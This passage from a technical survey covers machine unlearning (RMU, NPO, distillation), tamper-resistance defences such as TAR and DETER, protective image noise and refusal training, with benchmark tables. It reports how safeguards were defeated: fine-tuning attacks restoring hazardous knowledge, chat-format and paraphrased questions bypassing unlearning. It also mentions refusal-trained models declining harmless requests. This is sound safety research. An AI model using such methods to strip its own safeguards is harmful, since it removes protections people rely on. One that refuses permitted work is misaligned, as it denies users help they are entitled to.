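The researchers used Wikitext, a collection of Wikipedia articles, as the retain set. They had also gathered harmless biology papers and computing passages, but RMU worked better when the retain set was clearly different from the forget set, because similar text could reteach the model what it had just unlearned. As a result, training gave the model no signal for distinguishing hazardous virology from ordinary virology.

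### NPO, a method based on outputs

Other methods work on the model's output probabilities. The simplest is gradient ascent, which reverses ordinary training and makes the forget set less and less probable. It has no natural stopping point, so the model can end up producing nonsense. *Negative Preference Optimization* (2024) introduced NPO to prevent this. NPO adapts a form of post-training in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers, but it uses only the worse ones. Its loss is

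L_NPO = (2/β) · average of log(1 + r^β)

where r is the probability that the current model gives a text in the forget set, divided by the probability that the original model gave it. The strength of the push against the text is proportional to r^β/(1 + r^β). If β = 1, the push has fallen to about 2% of its initial strength by the time the text is a hundredth as probable as before. If β is close to zero, the push hardly weakens and NPO turns into gradient ascent, as *Modality-Aware Neuron Pruning for Unlearning in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) notes.

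### The original results

Li and colleagues applied RMU to three open-weight models. The table shows the models' scores before and after. Scores are percentages, except on MT-Bench, a conversation test.

| Model | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B | 63.7 → 31.2 | 44.0 → 28.2 | 58.1 → 57.1 | 7.33 → 7.10 |
| Yi 34B | 75.3 → 30.7 | 49.7 → 29.0 | 72.6 → 70.6 | 7.65 → 7.59 |
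| Mixtral 8x7B | 74.8 → 34.0 | 52.0 → 30.8 | 68.2 → 67.1 | 8.30 → 8.17 |

RMU lowered MMLU scores by between one and two points, a large improvement on earlier methods. One of them, LLMU, left Zephyr's biology score at 59.5% but reduced its MT-Bench score to 1.00, the lowest possible.

The researchers also withheld 122 biology questions that were too sensitive to publish. Zephyr's accuracy on these was similar to its WMDP score both before and after unlearning, so the effect extended beyond the published questions. They did not try to remove knowledge of chemistry because they were unsure that the benefit would outweigh the damage.

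The biology scores may be low partly because RMU disrupts the model's reading of the questions. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer gets 46% right, so a model that had lost only the knowledge might be expected to score above 31%. Li and colleagues also ran an automated search for prompts that would make Yi answer one hazardous question from each field. The search succeeded on the original model in fewer than 50 steps, but the unlearned model was still producing gibberish after 2,500.

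### Losses in neighbouring subjects

The average MMLU score hides most of the damage. Li and colleagues gave these scores for individual subjects when they tested CUT, the earlier version:

| MMLU subject | Zephyr 7B | Yi 34B |
|---|---|---|
| Virology | 52.4 → 22.9 | 56.6 → 27.7 |
| Computer security | 63.0 → 50.0 | 84.0 → 46.0 |
| College biology | 65.3 → 64.6 | 88.2 → 81.9 |
| College computer science | 50.0 → 47.0 | 67.0 → 52.0 |
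| All 57 subjects | 58.5 → 57.0 | 72.9 → 69.0 |

Both models scored at about chance on the virology questions, although these are introductory and could come up in a nursing course. Li and colleagues report the same pattern for RMU, which largely preserved scores in college biology and computer science but greatly reduced them in virology and computer security.

They also used RMU to remove school subjects from Zephyr. When they removed international and professional law, the score for those subjects fell from 56.7% to 27.8%. The score for jurisprudence, which they wanted to keep, fell from 71.3% to 37.0%. Removing economics did less harm to the related subject of econometrics, where the score fell from 45.6% to 41.2%. Image generators have the same problem. *On the Limitations and Prospects of Machine Unlearning for Generative AI* gives the example of a model that loses some of its ability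 to imitate Monet when it unlearns the style of Van Gogh.

Even the usual target, a chance-level score of 25% on WMDP, involves losing some harmless knowledge. *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026) reviewed 128 of the cybersecurity questions and judged 20 of them harmless, such as which command changes a file's permissions. Its model, Gemma 2 9B, initially scored 58%. If the model kept that accuracy on the harmless questions and guessed on the rest, it would score about 30%. A score of 25% would therefore suggest that it had also lost some everyday computing knowledge.

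### What a forget set leaves out

Li and colleagues' forget set for biology consisted of the papers that the WMDP questions came from. For cybersecurity, they searched the code-sharing site GitHub for terms related to hacking and had a language model select the most relevant passages. To remove a person's data at their request, the developer needs texts about that person.

The model should also lose related facts and wordings that are not in the forget set. *Machine Unlearning in Generative AI* calls this generalisability and illustrates it with a model trained on bank records. The model may no longer answer a question about a named customer's income, but still reveal it when somebody asks for any customer's income without giving a name.

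*ShadowBench* (2026) tests for this kind of indirect knowledge. In one experiment, the researchers tried to remove knowledge of Elon Musk from several models. A Qwen reasoning model could no longer recall the target texts directly, but it still scored between 58% and 69% on the indirect test, and its written reasoning identified the target more than 89% of the time. Unlearning removed more knowledge from a Llama model but also damaged its general performance. Its accuracy on neighbouring knowledge fell to 48.4%, and its uncertainty on ordinary text rose to about that of choosing each token from 57 equally likely ones.

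### Fluency and invented answers

*OpenUnlearning* (Dorna, Mekala and colleagues, 2025) compared eight methods under the same conditions. It used TOFU, a test in which a model learns about 200 fictitious authors and then has to forget some of them. Here, Llama 3.2 1B had to forget a tenth of the material, and each method had 27 attempts to find good settings. Higher scores are better, but forgetting too much is also a fault.

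| Model | Forgetting | Privacy | Utility | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never trained on the forget set | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.58 |
| SimNPO, a simpler variant of NPO | 0.32 | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.53 |
| RMU | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.52 |
| NPO | 0.52 | 0.06 | 0.99 | 0.15 |
| GradDiff (gradient ascent plus training on the retain set) | 0.97 | 0.003 | 0.79 | 0.009 |

The privacy score measures how hard it is to tell that a model once trained on the forgotten texts. A model that never trained on them scores 0.31 for forgetting, because it can get some of the answers right without them. GradDiff scores 0.97 for forgetting, so it makes the true answers much less likely than that model does, which reveals that something has been removed.

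RMU came second overall but had the lowest utility of the eight methods. The utility score combines general performance with fluency on questions about the forgotten authors, so part of RMU's low score may come from gibberish answers to those questions rather than wider damage to the model. The overall ranking uses the harmonic mean, which a single low score drags down, and Dorna and colleagues found that other ways of ranking the methods gave very different results.

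Newer methods have improved somewhat on RMU. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) reports a method with lower WMDP scores than RMU on Llama 3 8B and Yi 34B, and slightly higher MMLU scores. The paper still reports a clear trade-off between removing hazardous knowledge and preserving general ability.

After unlearning, a model can also stay fluent but make things up. *On the Limitations and Prospects of Machine Unlearning for Generative AI* describes a Llama model that two researchers had trained to forget Harry Potter. When asked who Harry Potter was, the model described him as a British actor, writer and director whose best friends were a talking cat and a dragon. This does little harm when the subject is fictional, but an invented answer about a medicine or a real person could do a lot. The paper argues that a model should learn to explain that it lacks the information, which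 requires an additional training goal.

Stopping unlearning at the right moment helps preserve fluency. In *Between Suppression and Collapse* (2026), researchers trained models to stop repeating political narratives, such as the claim that the US will abandon Taiwan. The models often stopped repeating a narrative before the quality of their writing broke down, so a developer could choose a version from between those two points. None of these versions was free of problems. In some tests with the names hidden, the models mentioned the real countries or people more often after unlearning than before.

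### Repeated deletion requests

A company that offers deletion to its users will have to unlearn many times. *MUSE* (2024), a test based on news articles and books, includes four deletion requests in a row, each covering about 800,000 tokens of news. General performance tended to fall significantly as the requests accumulated, with both gradient ascent and NPO.

Some of this loss is avoidable. *A mean teacher algorithm for unlearning of language models* (2025) repeated the experiment with a larger retain set drawn from pretraining text, and both its own method and a version of NPO preserved performance well. But four requests are few, and *FIT to Forget* (2026) found that although a single removal did little harm to Llama 3 8B, performance declined rapidly within 25 requests. That test used gradient ascent, the least stable method, so NPO or RMU might withstand more requests.

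The losses can grow faster than the number of requests. *Adaptive Localization of Knowledge Negation for Continual LLM Unlearning* (2026) compared carrying out unlearning requests one after another on the same model with carrying out each request on a fresh copy. At a similar level of forgetting, the successive requests did more damage, and the gap widened with each one. The researchers think this happens because earlier rounds have already weakened some of the material in later requests, so a full round of unlearning on it goes too far.

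*Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning* (2026) tried to reduce the damage by adding a term to SimNPO's loss that separates the activations of forgotten and retained text. These are the scores on the four MUSE news requests:

| Method | Retained knowledge, after request 1 → 4 | Forgetting, after request 1 → 4 |
|---|---|---|
| SimNPO | 0.475 → 0.298 | 0.556 → 1.000 |
| SimNPO with the added term | 0.423 → 0.410 | 0.839 → 0.604 |

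The added term almost stopped the loss of wanted knowledge, but forgetting became weaker with each request. When the researchers reduced the term to about a third of its strength, retained knowledge fell to 0.061. *Preserving Utility in Continual LLM Unlearning via Orthogonal Projections* (2026) reports better results from limiting each update to changes that interfere little with earlier deletions. In the same tests, two older methods designed for repeated requests could not maintain both forgetting and general performance.

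*SoK* (2025), a survey of unlearning, describes a 3% performance loss per request as optimistic and predicts that users will submit far more than 20 requests. At that rate, 20 requests would leave 0.97²⁰, or about 54%, of the original performance. The survey suggests instead unlearning the entire accumulated forget set each time. Starting from the original model would prevent the losses from compounding, but the company would have to keep that model and the data people had asked it to delete.

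### Whether the knowledge is gone

A model usually stops repeating a text before it loses the knowledge in it. *Understanding Machine Unlearning Through the Lens of Mode Connectivity* (2026) created a series of models between an original and its unlearned version by mixing their weights in different proportions. As the share of unlearned weights rose, word-for-word overlap with the forget set fell first and knowledge of its content fell later. A tester who checks only the wording could therefore conclude too early that the knowledge is gone. Dorna and colleagues cite a study in which paraphrasing the questions raised the scores of supposedly unlearned models as much as tenfold.

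*Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow* (Arditi and Chughtai, 2024) found that RMU works partly by flooding the model's internal signals with junk whenever hazardous text appears. Removing the junk made the model mostly coherent again and restored much, but not all, of its hazardous knowledge. A second, deeper effect therefore kept the rest out of reach. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) cites a later attack that restored a model's entire original score on the biology questions without changing its weights.

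*Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) offers a mathematical explanation. The final part of a model, which turns activations into words, can learn to ignore a piece of knowledge. This limits what appears in the answers without reducing the information in the earlier activations.

*A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) nevertheless classes RMU and NPO as erasure. It counts knowledge as erased if no prompt, password or trigger can bring it back while the weights stay the same, even if light further training may restore some of it. This is a reasonable standard for a model that people can use only through a company's website, although the results with paraphrased questions suggest that some unlearned models would fail it. The standard is too weak for an open-weight model, because anyone can download the model, inspect its activations and train it further.

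As with other post-training defences, further training can restore what RMU or NPO removed. Li and colleagues found this when they fine-tuned an unlearned model on text about cybersecurity. They had designed RMU for companies that keep their weights private and can repeat the unlearning after a customer fine-tunes the model. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) tests whether the restored knowledge was still in the model or was learned afresh. In the test, a model is retrained on some of the forgotten facts and then answers questions about others. If it recalls those too, they must have remained in the weights.

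### Distillation after unlearning

Lee and colleagues showed why changing a model's outputs is not enough to remove what it has learned. They trained one small model on English and Korean text and another on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the English model's outputs until the two behaved almost identically. When they fine-tuned both on Korean, the bilingual model relearned it much faster than the English model learned it. A randomly initialised model, also trained to copy the English model's outputs, learned Korean about as slowly as the English model. The traces of Korean were in the bilingual model's original weights, and copying outputs did not transfer them to the new model.

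A developer can use this by unlearning first and then distilling the unlearned model into a new one. This worked with three unlearning methods, including RMU, though the new model also inherits the unlearned model's faults. In an arithmetic experiment, RMU was supposed to remove multiplication and division but keep addition and subtraction. It reduced accuracy on multiplication and division to 6.8%, but left only 62% accuracy on addition and subtraction. A method that trains the model to be as uncertain as possible about unwanted material achieved 1.3% and 80% respectively, and distillation gave better results with it than with RMU.

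To save computation, Lee and colleagues also tried starting from a damaged copy of the unlearned model instead of a blank one:

θ_start = (1 − m)·θ_unlearned + m·b·N

Here N is random noise, b sets its strength, and m, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the old model to overwrite. A larger m makes the knowledge harder to restore, but the copy then needs more training to recover its other abilities. At its strongest, the method matched the resistance of a model trained from scratch on perfectly filtered data, while using 60–80% of the computation and needing labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data.

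The repair reduces the need for labels much more than the need for computation. If the original training run had cost $100 million, the repair would still cost $60–80 million. It makes more sense for developers who already distil large models into smaller ones that are cheaper to run. They can apply unlearning to the large model before distilling it at little extra cost, although only the smaller model gains the protection.

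The 60–80% figure comes from small models and artificial tasks. Lee and colleagues also tested the method on WMDP with Gemma 2 2B, using text equal to only 0.015% of the original pretraining data. The hazardous knowledge became harder to restore, but the MMLU score was 4.88% lower on average, and some other methods offered a similar trade-off. The researchers attribute this to the short training and expect developers with more resources to do better. Even then, distillation only slows relearning, because someone with the weights and enough suitable text can teach the new model the missing subject from scratch.

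## Anti-fine-tuning: TAR, DETER and protected images

Fine-tuning can undo refusal training as well as unlearning, sometimes by accident. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, found that training on harmless examples could weaken the safeguards of models that had learned to follow instructions. A company that fine-tunes a chatbot on its product manuals may therefore find that it answers requests the original would have refused. Some anti-fine-tuning methods try to prevent this damage, and others protect pictures from image models.

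### Accidents and attacks

A developer may want to keep ordinary users from removing a safeguard by accident, or to stop anyone from removing it on purpose. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2024) treats these as separate problems, and deliberate removal is much harder to prevent. People who attack an open-weight model work on their own computers, can retry as often as they like and need to succeed only once. The developer also cannot "unrelease" the model, as *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) points out. If somebody defeats the defence a year later, every downloaded copy is vulnerable.

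An attacker needs a model that is still useful after the attack, so *A Few Steps Further* (2026) counts a defence as successful if the attacked model still refuses harmful requests, or if it complies but has lost its general ability. By this definition alone, a developer could succeed by ruining the model before release. Tamirisa and colleagues note that replacing the weights with random noise would give strong tamper resistance, but nobody could use the result. A fair test must therefore also measure the defended model's abilities before any attack.

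### How TAR works

TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance) simulates tampering attacks during training. Tamirisa and colleagues applied it to Llama 3 8B Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta, mainly to restrict access to hazardous knowledge.

1. Add an ordinary safeguard. TAR starts with an unlearning method similar to RMU.
2. Simulate an opponent. In the inner loop, the program fine-tunes a temporary version of the model for 64 steps, usually on hazardous text. For biology it chooses among six variants of this attack.
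3. Measure how far the attack got. At several points along the 64 steps, the program calculates a tamper-resistance loss on hazardous text that the simulated opponent has not seen.
4. Correct the original model. In the outer loop, the program discards the attacked version and changes the original weights so that the same attack would achieve less. It also applies a retain loss, which protects ordinary ability.

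The program repeats steps 2 to 4 for 750 rounds. Altogether, it looks for the weights θ that minimise

λ_TR · average of L_TR(attack(θ)) + λ_retain · L_retain(θ)

where attack(θ) stands for the weights after a simulated attack and the two λs set the importance of each goal. The retain loss L_retain is the model's ordinary prediction loss on harmless text plus the squared distance between its activations on that text and those it had after step 1.

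Step 4 would take a huge amount of computation if the program had to trace the effect of each original weight through all 64 steps of the attack. TAR instead treats the attack as a fixed shift in the weights, so it can apply the gradient calculated for the attacked model directly to the original one.

The choice of L_TR made a large difference. When the objective was to maximise the opponent's prediction loss, the model learned to make that loss rise sharply for the first few steps, after which the opponent quickly recovered. Tamirisa and colleagues instead rewarded entropy, or uncertainty. The goal was for the model to still spread its predictions evenly over all 128,256 tokens in its vocabulary after the attack, which gives a loss of ln 128,256, or about 11.8. By the end of training, this impeded the simulated opponent at every step.

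### The original results

Tamirisa and colleagues tested the models with up to 26 fine-tuning attacks of 500 steps each. The scores below are in per cent. The general score is MMLU without the subjects closest to the hazardous one.

| Subject and defence | General knowledge | Hazardous knowledge | Hazardous knowledge after attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, none | 67.3 | 70.5 | 70.5 |
| Biology, RMU | 65.8 | 31.2 | 64.9 |
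| Biology, TAR | 54.7 | 28.1 | 35.2 |
| Chemistry, none | 68.2 | 47.8 | 47.8 |
| Chemistry, RMU | 67.6 | 27.5 | 46.0 |
| Chemistry, TAR | 56.5 | 28.4 | 27.1 |
| Cybersecurity, none | 68.2 | 46.4 | 46.4 |
| Cybersecurity, RMU | 66.8 | 29.5 | 42.2 |
| Cybersecurity, TAR | 60.7 | 23.6 | 28.6 |

RMU's protection almost disappeared, while TAR's mostly held. But TAR lowered general-knowledge scores by 10.6 points on average, compared with about 1.2 for RMU. In biology, more than half of TAR's loss came from the initial safeguard, which lowered the general score from 67.3% to 59.7% before the rehearsed attacks.

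The rest depends on how much weight (λ_TR) the developer gives to tamper resistance. With λ_TR = 1, the biology model scored 62.5% on general knowledge and, after the attacks, 39.9% on hazardous questions. Raising λ_TR to 4 lowered the hazardous score by 4.7 points and the general knowledge score by 7.8 points.

TAR also needs far more training than ordinary unlearning. Its 750 rounds contain 48,000 simulated fine-tuning steps, while RMU took 250 steps in the same comparison. The researchers used eight specialised chips for a model with eight billion weights, and they list the computing power needed for larger models as an unsolved problem. Longer simulated fine-tuning runs gave longer protection, so a developer can increase resistance by using more computing power.

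A version of TAR for refusals achieved less. After attacks, attempts to trick the model into answering harmful requests succeeded 63.9% of the time, compared with 72.5% for the undefended model. Before any attack, they succeeded more often than on the undefended model, at 31.4% compared with 14.7%. The defence also lowered the model's score on the conversation test MT-Bench from 8.1 to 6.3.

People with harmless purposes could still fine-tune the TAR models. Training the biology version on economics texts raised its economics score from 59.7% to 64.7%, and its hazardous score rose by only two points. However, Tamirisa and colleagues warn that the fine-tuned model may perform badly if legitimate users include hazardous material in their data. A hospital that trains a model on articles about infectious disease could get poor results and not know why.

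### How TAR held up

Qi and colleagues repeated three of the original attacks on the biology model five times each. Tamirisa and colleagues had reported that two of these attacks failed completely and the third partly succeeded. In its best run, each attack raised the hazardous score above 60%, not far below the undefended model's 70.5%. Small changes to how the attacks were run made them succeed more consistently. Qi and colleagues found the same weakness in RepNoise, another defence for open-weight models.

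The original version of the TAR paper claimed resistance to as many as 5,000 steps of fine-tuning. Tamirisa and colleagues later found that a fault in a software library had made the tests reuse data orders from training, which explained part of the gap between that claim and later results. They corrected the fault and now report consistent protection for 500 steps and variable results at 1,000.

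Qi and colleagues also found that the first released biology model still had much of the knowledge TAR was meant to remove. It scored about 25% in the standard test, but above 45% when they asked it the same questions in a chat format. The retain set had included a lot of biology by mistake, so TAR had preserved some of this knowledge. Tamirisa and colleagues cleaned the retain set and released a second version, which no longer had this problem.

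The second TAR model was worse at harmless biology. Qi and colleagues asked it 100 basic questions, such as what microbiology is, and it often replied with nonsense. They measured fluency by GPT-2's perplexity on the answers, which was about 4 for the original model and 16 for the second TAR model. A perplexity of 4 means that predicting each token is as hard, on average, as choosing among four equally likely ones.

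The damage extended to subjects unrelated to biology. These are the scores before TAR and for the second version:

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 65.7 | 55.0 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 74.4 | 4.8 |
| BBH (varied reasoning tasks) | 56.1 | 24.9 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 54.7 | 21.1 |
| SORRY-Bench (harmful requests answered) | 22.2 | 32.2 |
| HEx-PHI (harmful requests answered) | 4.3 | 18.8 |

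MMLU only requires a choice between four options, so its scores did not reveal most of the problem. Working out a mathematics question usually takes several coherent sentences, which the TAR model often could not produce. The last two rows show that the model also answered harmful requests of other kinds more often. Qi and colleagues suspect that the additional training made it forget some of its earlier refusal training.

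They recommend that developers state exactly which attacks a defence can withstand, as manufacturers do with safes. One rating for safes means that an expert with common burglary tools will need more than 15 minutes to break in. For TAR, developers would have to state the types of fine-tuning covered, the number of steps and how many times testers tried to break the defence.

### Several defences under one protocol

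Developers of these defences usually choose their own attacks and tests, which makes their results hard to compare. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested 21 open-weight models, including five versions of Llama 3 8B Instruct with added defences, against the same nine kinds of tampering. For each model and attack, they tried 40 combinations of settings and kept the most harmful result that lowered the model's general score by no more than a tenth. This limit matters because some attacks made models appear dangerous while destroying their ability to give useful help.

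They scored answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1 according to how compliant, specific and convincing they were. Every model reached at least 0.74 under its worst attack. TAR lowered the worst score from 0.88 to 0.76, but it also lowered the score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, from about 45% to 18%. About eight points of that loss came from answers in the wrong format, and the rest came from wrong answers.

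Hossain and colleagues then applied seven defences to three models, using the original developers' recommended settings. Two of them, CTRL and T-Vaccine, reduced the Llama models' MMLU-Pro scores from 38–46% to 7–9%, about the same as guessing. Even so, the average harmfulness after deliberate attacks was at least 0.70. Four other defences left average harmfulness within 0.04 of the undefended level on two of the models. TAR lowered it from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model and had no effect on the other two.

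The results were slightly better for accidental damage. After fine-tuning on harmless data, the Llama model had an average harmfulness of 0.35 without a defence and 0.26 with one called CRL, which did not noticeably lower the MMLU-Pro score. A developer who mainly worries about careless users could reasonably choose CRL, although it gave almost no protection against deliberate attacks.

The comparison mostly covers models with up to eight billion weights. A few tests on models with 32 and 70 billion weights found them just as easy to alter. The comparison measures refusals, whereas TAR was mainly meant to remove knowledge, so it is weaker evidence of how durable that removal is than the tests by Qi and colleagues. It does confirm that TAR greatly reduces a model's general ability.

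### DETER: suppression during pretraining

The work on filtered biology text showed that models that never learned a subject resist retraining better than models that learned it and then unlearned it. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) tried to strengthen this effect by filtering a subject out and also training the model against it throughout pretraining. Like Rathi and Radford, they used medicine as the test subject.

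Glarou and Jaggi used a classifier to rank a collection of educational web pages by medical content. They removed the highest-ranked pages, which made up 20% of all tokens, and set aside the most medical quarter of these for suppression. After every 50 ordinary training steps on the remaining text, they took one step of gradient ascent on the suppression set, which made those texts less probable under the model. This added only about 2% to the number of steps.

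Gradient ascent can ruin a finished model, but during pretraining the ordinary steps keep rebuilding general ability. Glarou and Jaggi also had to separate the ascent steps from the ordinary ones in the optimiser, the part of the program that uses running averages of past gradients to turn new gradients into weight changes. In a small test model, the loss on biology papers rose by 25.6 when both kinds of step shared these averages, compared with 0.57 when the averages were separate.

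To measure resistance, they fine-tuned each model on medical papers and counted the tokens it needed before it predicted such papers as well as a model pretrained without a filter. The table shows results for models with about one billion weights. The losses are differences from the unfiltered model before any fine-tuning, and lower is better.

| Method | Fine-tuning tokens needed | General text | General questions | Biology questions |
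|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document filter | 0.10 million | −0.02 | +0.03 | +0.44 |
| Token filter | 0.23 million | +0.06 | +0.12 | +1.01 |
| Document filter, then RMU | 0.15 million | +0.06 | +0.16 | +1.13 |
| DETER | 2.09 million | +0.01 | +0.16 | +0.59 |

DETER needed 20.36 times as many fine-tuning tokens as the document filter alone. Loss on general text hardly changed, but this understates the harm to performance. Loss on general MMLU questions rose by 0.16, which means the model gave the correct answers a probability roughly 15% lower than the unfiltered model did. The increase for biology was larger, but three quarters of it came from the document filter, which DETER also uses.

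Stronger suppression at first adds much resistance for little general loss, but beyond a certain point the resistance stops growing and the loss rises quickly. This trade-off improved with model size. The advantage over the document filter grew from about 3 times at 113 million weights to 13.5 times at 521 million and 20 times at one billion. Glarou and Jaggi pretrained only one model for each setting, so the exact ratios are uncertain, but the trend is encouraging for developers of larger models.

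The protection is still small in absolute terms. Two million tokens is about 1.5 million words, or 0.01% of the model's pretraining data. When fine-tuning continued to 0.08%, the DETER model scored no lower on medical questions than one trained with a token filter. DETER therefore only delays an attacker and, as with filtering, the delay would matter most for a subject on which suitable text is scarce.

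DETER depends on a good classifier even more than ordinary filtering does. If the classifier wrongly flags a harmless document, filtering leaves it out, but DETER may train the model against it.

### Companies that sell fine-tuning

Some AI companies fine-tune models on examples that customers upload. The company keeps the weights, so it has options that the developer of an open-weight model lacks. It can strengthen the model beforehand, control the training run, or repair the model afterwards. *Antibody* (2026) describes the usual difficulty, which is that the customer's data mixes useful examples, such as mathematics problems with solutions, with some harmful ones, whether included deliberately or not. The company has to limit the effect of the harmful examples while still letting the model learn from the useful ones.

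Booster strengthens the model against harmful fine-tuning beforehand, during safety training. It simulates a small step of harmful fine-tuning and changes the weights so that this step brings little improvement on harmful examples. TAR works on a similar principle but simulates much longer fine-tuning.

Hossain and colleagues tested Booster against a deliberately weak attack, a short training run in which 2% of the examples were harmful. This is closer to what a company might face when it controls the training itself. After the researchers tuned Booster's settings, it reduced harmfulness on Alibaba's Qwen3 8B from 0.56 to 0.07. On the base version of Llama 3 8B, it reduced harmfulness only to 0.41, and against full-strength attacks it failed on every model.

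This protection affects even customers whose data is harmless. On Llama 3 8B Instruct, Booster lowered the MMLU-Pro score by 14 points with its default settings and by eight after tuning. A customer who wants a legal or medical assistant would start with a weaker model than the company could have offered.

*Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) examines the effect on customers more directly, comparing a newer method, BECON, with Booster and other defences on three tasks: judging whether film reviews are positive, sorting news by topic and solving school mathematics problems. The training data included harmful examples. BECON made the model less likely to give harmful answers and remained competitive in accuracy on the customers' tasks. However, good results on film reviews are weak evidence for a demanding customer, because a model can sort reviews well even if its broader knowledge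 has declined.

Defences can also fail during long training runs. In *Safety Anchor* (2026), some defences failed by the fifth pass through the customer's data, while the paper's own method lasted 50 passes. That method requires the company to choose a set of reference inputs, called safety anchors, before the customer's training starts.

All these defences rely on assumptions about the attacker, and TAR provides the clearest measurement of how much this matters. An early version was not trained against one type of attack, which later brought the hazardous score back to 58.7%. When Tamirisa and colleagues added that type to the training, the score after such attacks fell to 29.7%. A company that runs its own service can make the same correction whenever a new attack appears, but the developer of an open-weight model has to anticipate the attack before release.

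### Pictures that models learn badly from

Anyone with a few photographs of a person can use DreamBooth, a well-known fine-tuning method, to make an image generator produce new pictures of that person. Anti-DreamBooth, a 2023 defence, adds faint noise to photographs before their owner publishes them, so that a model fine-tuned on the photographs produces distorted faces. Glaze, also from 2023, alters artworks to stop models from imitating the artist's style. Both tools leave the model unchanged but slightly damage the pictures they protect.

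*Anti-Diffusion* (Zheng, Xie and colleagues, 2025) describes a successor to Anti-DreamBooth that repeats three steps. First, the program finds a numerical description of the photograph that works well with the image model. It then changes the pixels, within a fixed limit, to make the model's predictions worse and to break the link between words and parts of the picture. Finally, it trains its own copy of the model on the altered photograph, as a misuser would, and starts again with the updated copy, so the pixel changes have to work against a model that is already adapting to them.

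They tested the protection by training DreamBooth models on altered photographs of faces:

| Protection | Generated pictures with no detectable face | Similarity to the real person (0–1) | Quality of the protected photograph (dB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 0.66 | unchanged |
| Anti-DreamBooth | 60% | 0.24 | 34.55 |
| Anti-Diffusion | 62% | 0.15 | 35.91 |

The last column gives the peak signal-to-noise ratio, which is higher when a picture has changed less. These figures mean that Anti-DreamBooth typically changes a pixel by about 4.8 levels on the usual brightness scale from 0 to 255, and Anti-Diffusion by about 4.1. These changes are hard to see in a busy photograph, but a photographer or painter may still object to them, especially in smooth areas such as skin or sky.

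Anti-DreamBooth's user also has to guess the words a misuser will use to describe the person. The share of generated pictures with no detectable face was 60% when the guess was correct and 37% when it was wrong. With Anti-Diffusion, which needs no such guess, the share stayed at 60% or above. But both tools were much less effective against LoRA, a fine-tuning method that needs fewer computing resources, where the share was only 21%.

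### Why protected pictures go out of date

The noise exploits how a particular kind of model processes images, so it may have no effect on a model that works differently. Abdel Magid, Chun and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Copying as Defense* using image editors, which alter a picture according to a written instruction. Editing does not involve training on the picture, but the protective noise works in much the same way and has the same weakness.

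They tested four kinds of protection on two recent editors, FLUX.1 Kontext and FIBO Edit. One was PhotoGuard, from 2023, which makes an editor's first processing stage treat a photograph like a plain grey image. The table shows how often the editors carried out the requested change, in per cent:

| Protection | FLUX, portraits | FLUX, full body | FIBO, portraits | FIBO, full body | Minutes per picture |
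|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.0 | 81.6 | 80.0 | 81.8 | – |
| PhotoGuard | 78.0 | 81.8 | 82.3 | 81.3 | under 1 |
| DeContext | 21.0 | 24.9 | 59.7 | 66.4 | 16–18 |
| Diff-PGD | 52.0 | 44.2 | 52.7 | 47.6 | 17–20 |
| Copying-as-Defense | 16.0 | 5.1 | 18.3 | 56.4 | 11–13 |

PhotoGuard had almost no effect on the new editors, even though the researchers recalculated its noise for them. A photograph protected in 2023, with noise calculated for an older model, would probably do no better.

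The two newest methods both target attention, the mechanism that sets how much an editor draws on each part of its input. For every part of the new picture, the editor divides its attention between the instruction, the original picture and the new picture itself, in shares that add up to one. DeContext reduces the original's share, which leaves more for the instruction. The editor can still produce the requested scene, though the person may look different. Copying-as-Defense raises the original's share towards one, which leaves little for the instruction, so the editor mostly reproduces the original picture.

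The newer protection, Copying-as-Defense, is also more visible than PhotoGuard. Its protected pictures scored between 0.31 and 0.39 on a scale of perceived difference where zero means identical, compared with 0.12 to 0.15 for PhotoGuard. It typically changed each pixel by about eight or nine brightness levels, roughly twice as much as in the Anti-Diffusion experiment. The owner can choose weaker noise, and in the full-body pictures, noise at two thirds of that strength still stopped nearly all edits by FLUX.

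Copying-as-Defense needs full access to the editor's weights to calculate its protective noise, so it cannot directly defend against closed commercial editors. Its success also varies between editors with public weights. On full-body pictures, it stopped FLUX almost completely, but FIBO still carried out more than half of the edits. Ordinary compression or resizing can also weaken protective noise, and Abdel Magid and colleagues did not test how well theirs survives either process.

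When a new model appears, a picture's owner can calculate new noise and replace the copy on their own website, but not the copies other people have already saved. Someone who fails to misuse a protected photograph today can keep it and try again with a newer model.

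## Refusal training: the safety tax on reasoning models

Refusal training teaches a model to decline requests that call for dangerous knowledge, but leaves that knowledge in the model. It needs little data or computing power. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained a capable model for about ten minutes on eight specialised chips, which cut the share of harmful questions it answered harmfully from 60% to under 1%. The training also nearly halved the model's accuracy on difficult mathematics and science questions. Newer methods avoid most of that loss, but models trained with them often decline more harmless requests.

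### How a model learns to refuse

The simplest method is supervised fine-tuning on harmful requests paired with refusals, which makes the words of the refusals more probable.

Preference training uses two answers to the same request, such as a refusal and a harmful answer. A common form is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023. It minimises

L_DPO = −average of log σ(β·log r₊ − β·log r₋)

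where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Here r₊ is the probability that the current model gives the better answer, divided by the probability that the model gave it before this training, and r₋ is the same ratio for the worse answer. In words, the loss falls when the better answer gains probability relative to the worse one. A larger β makes the pressure fade sooner, which keeps the model closer to its starting point.

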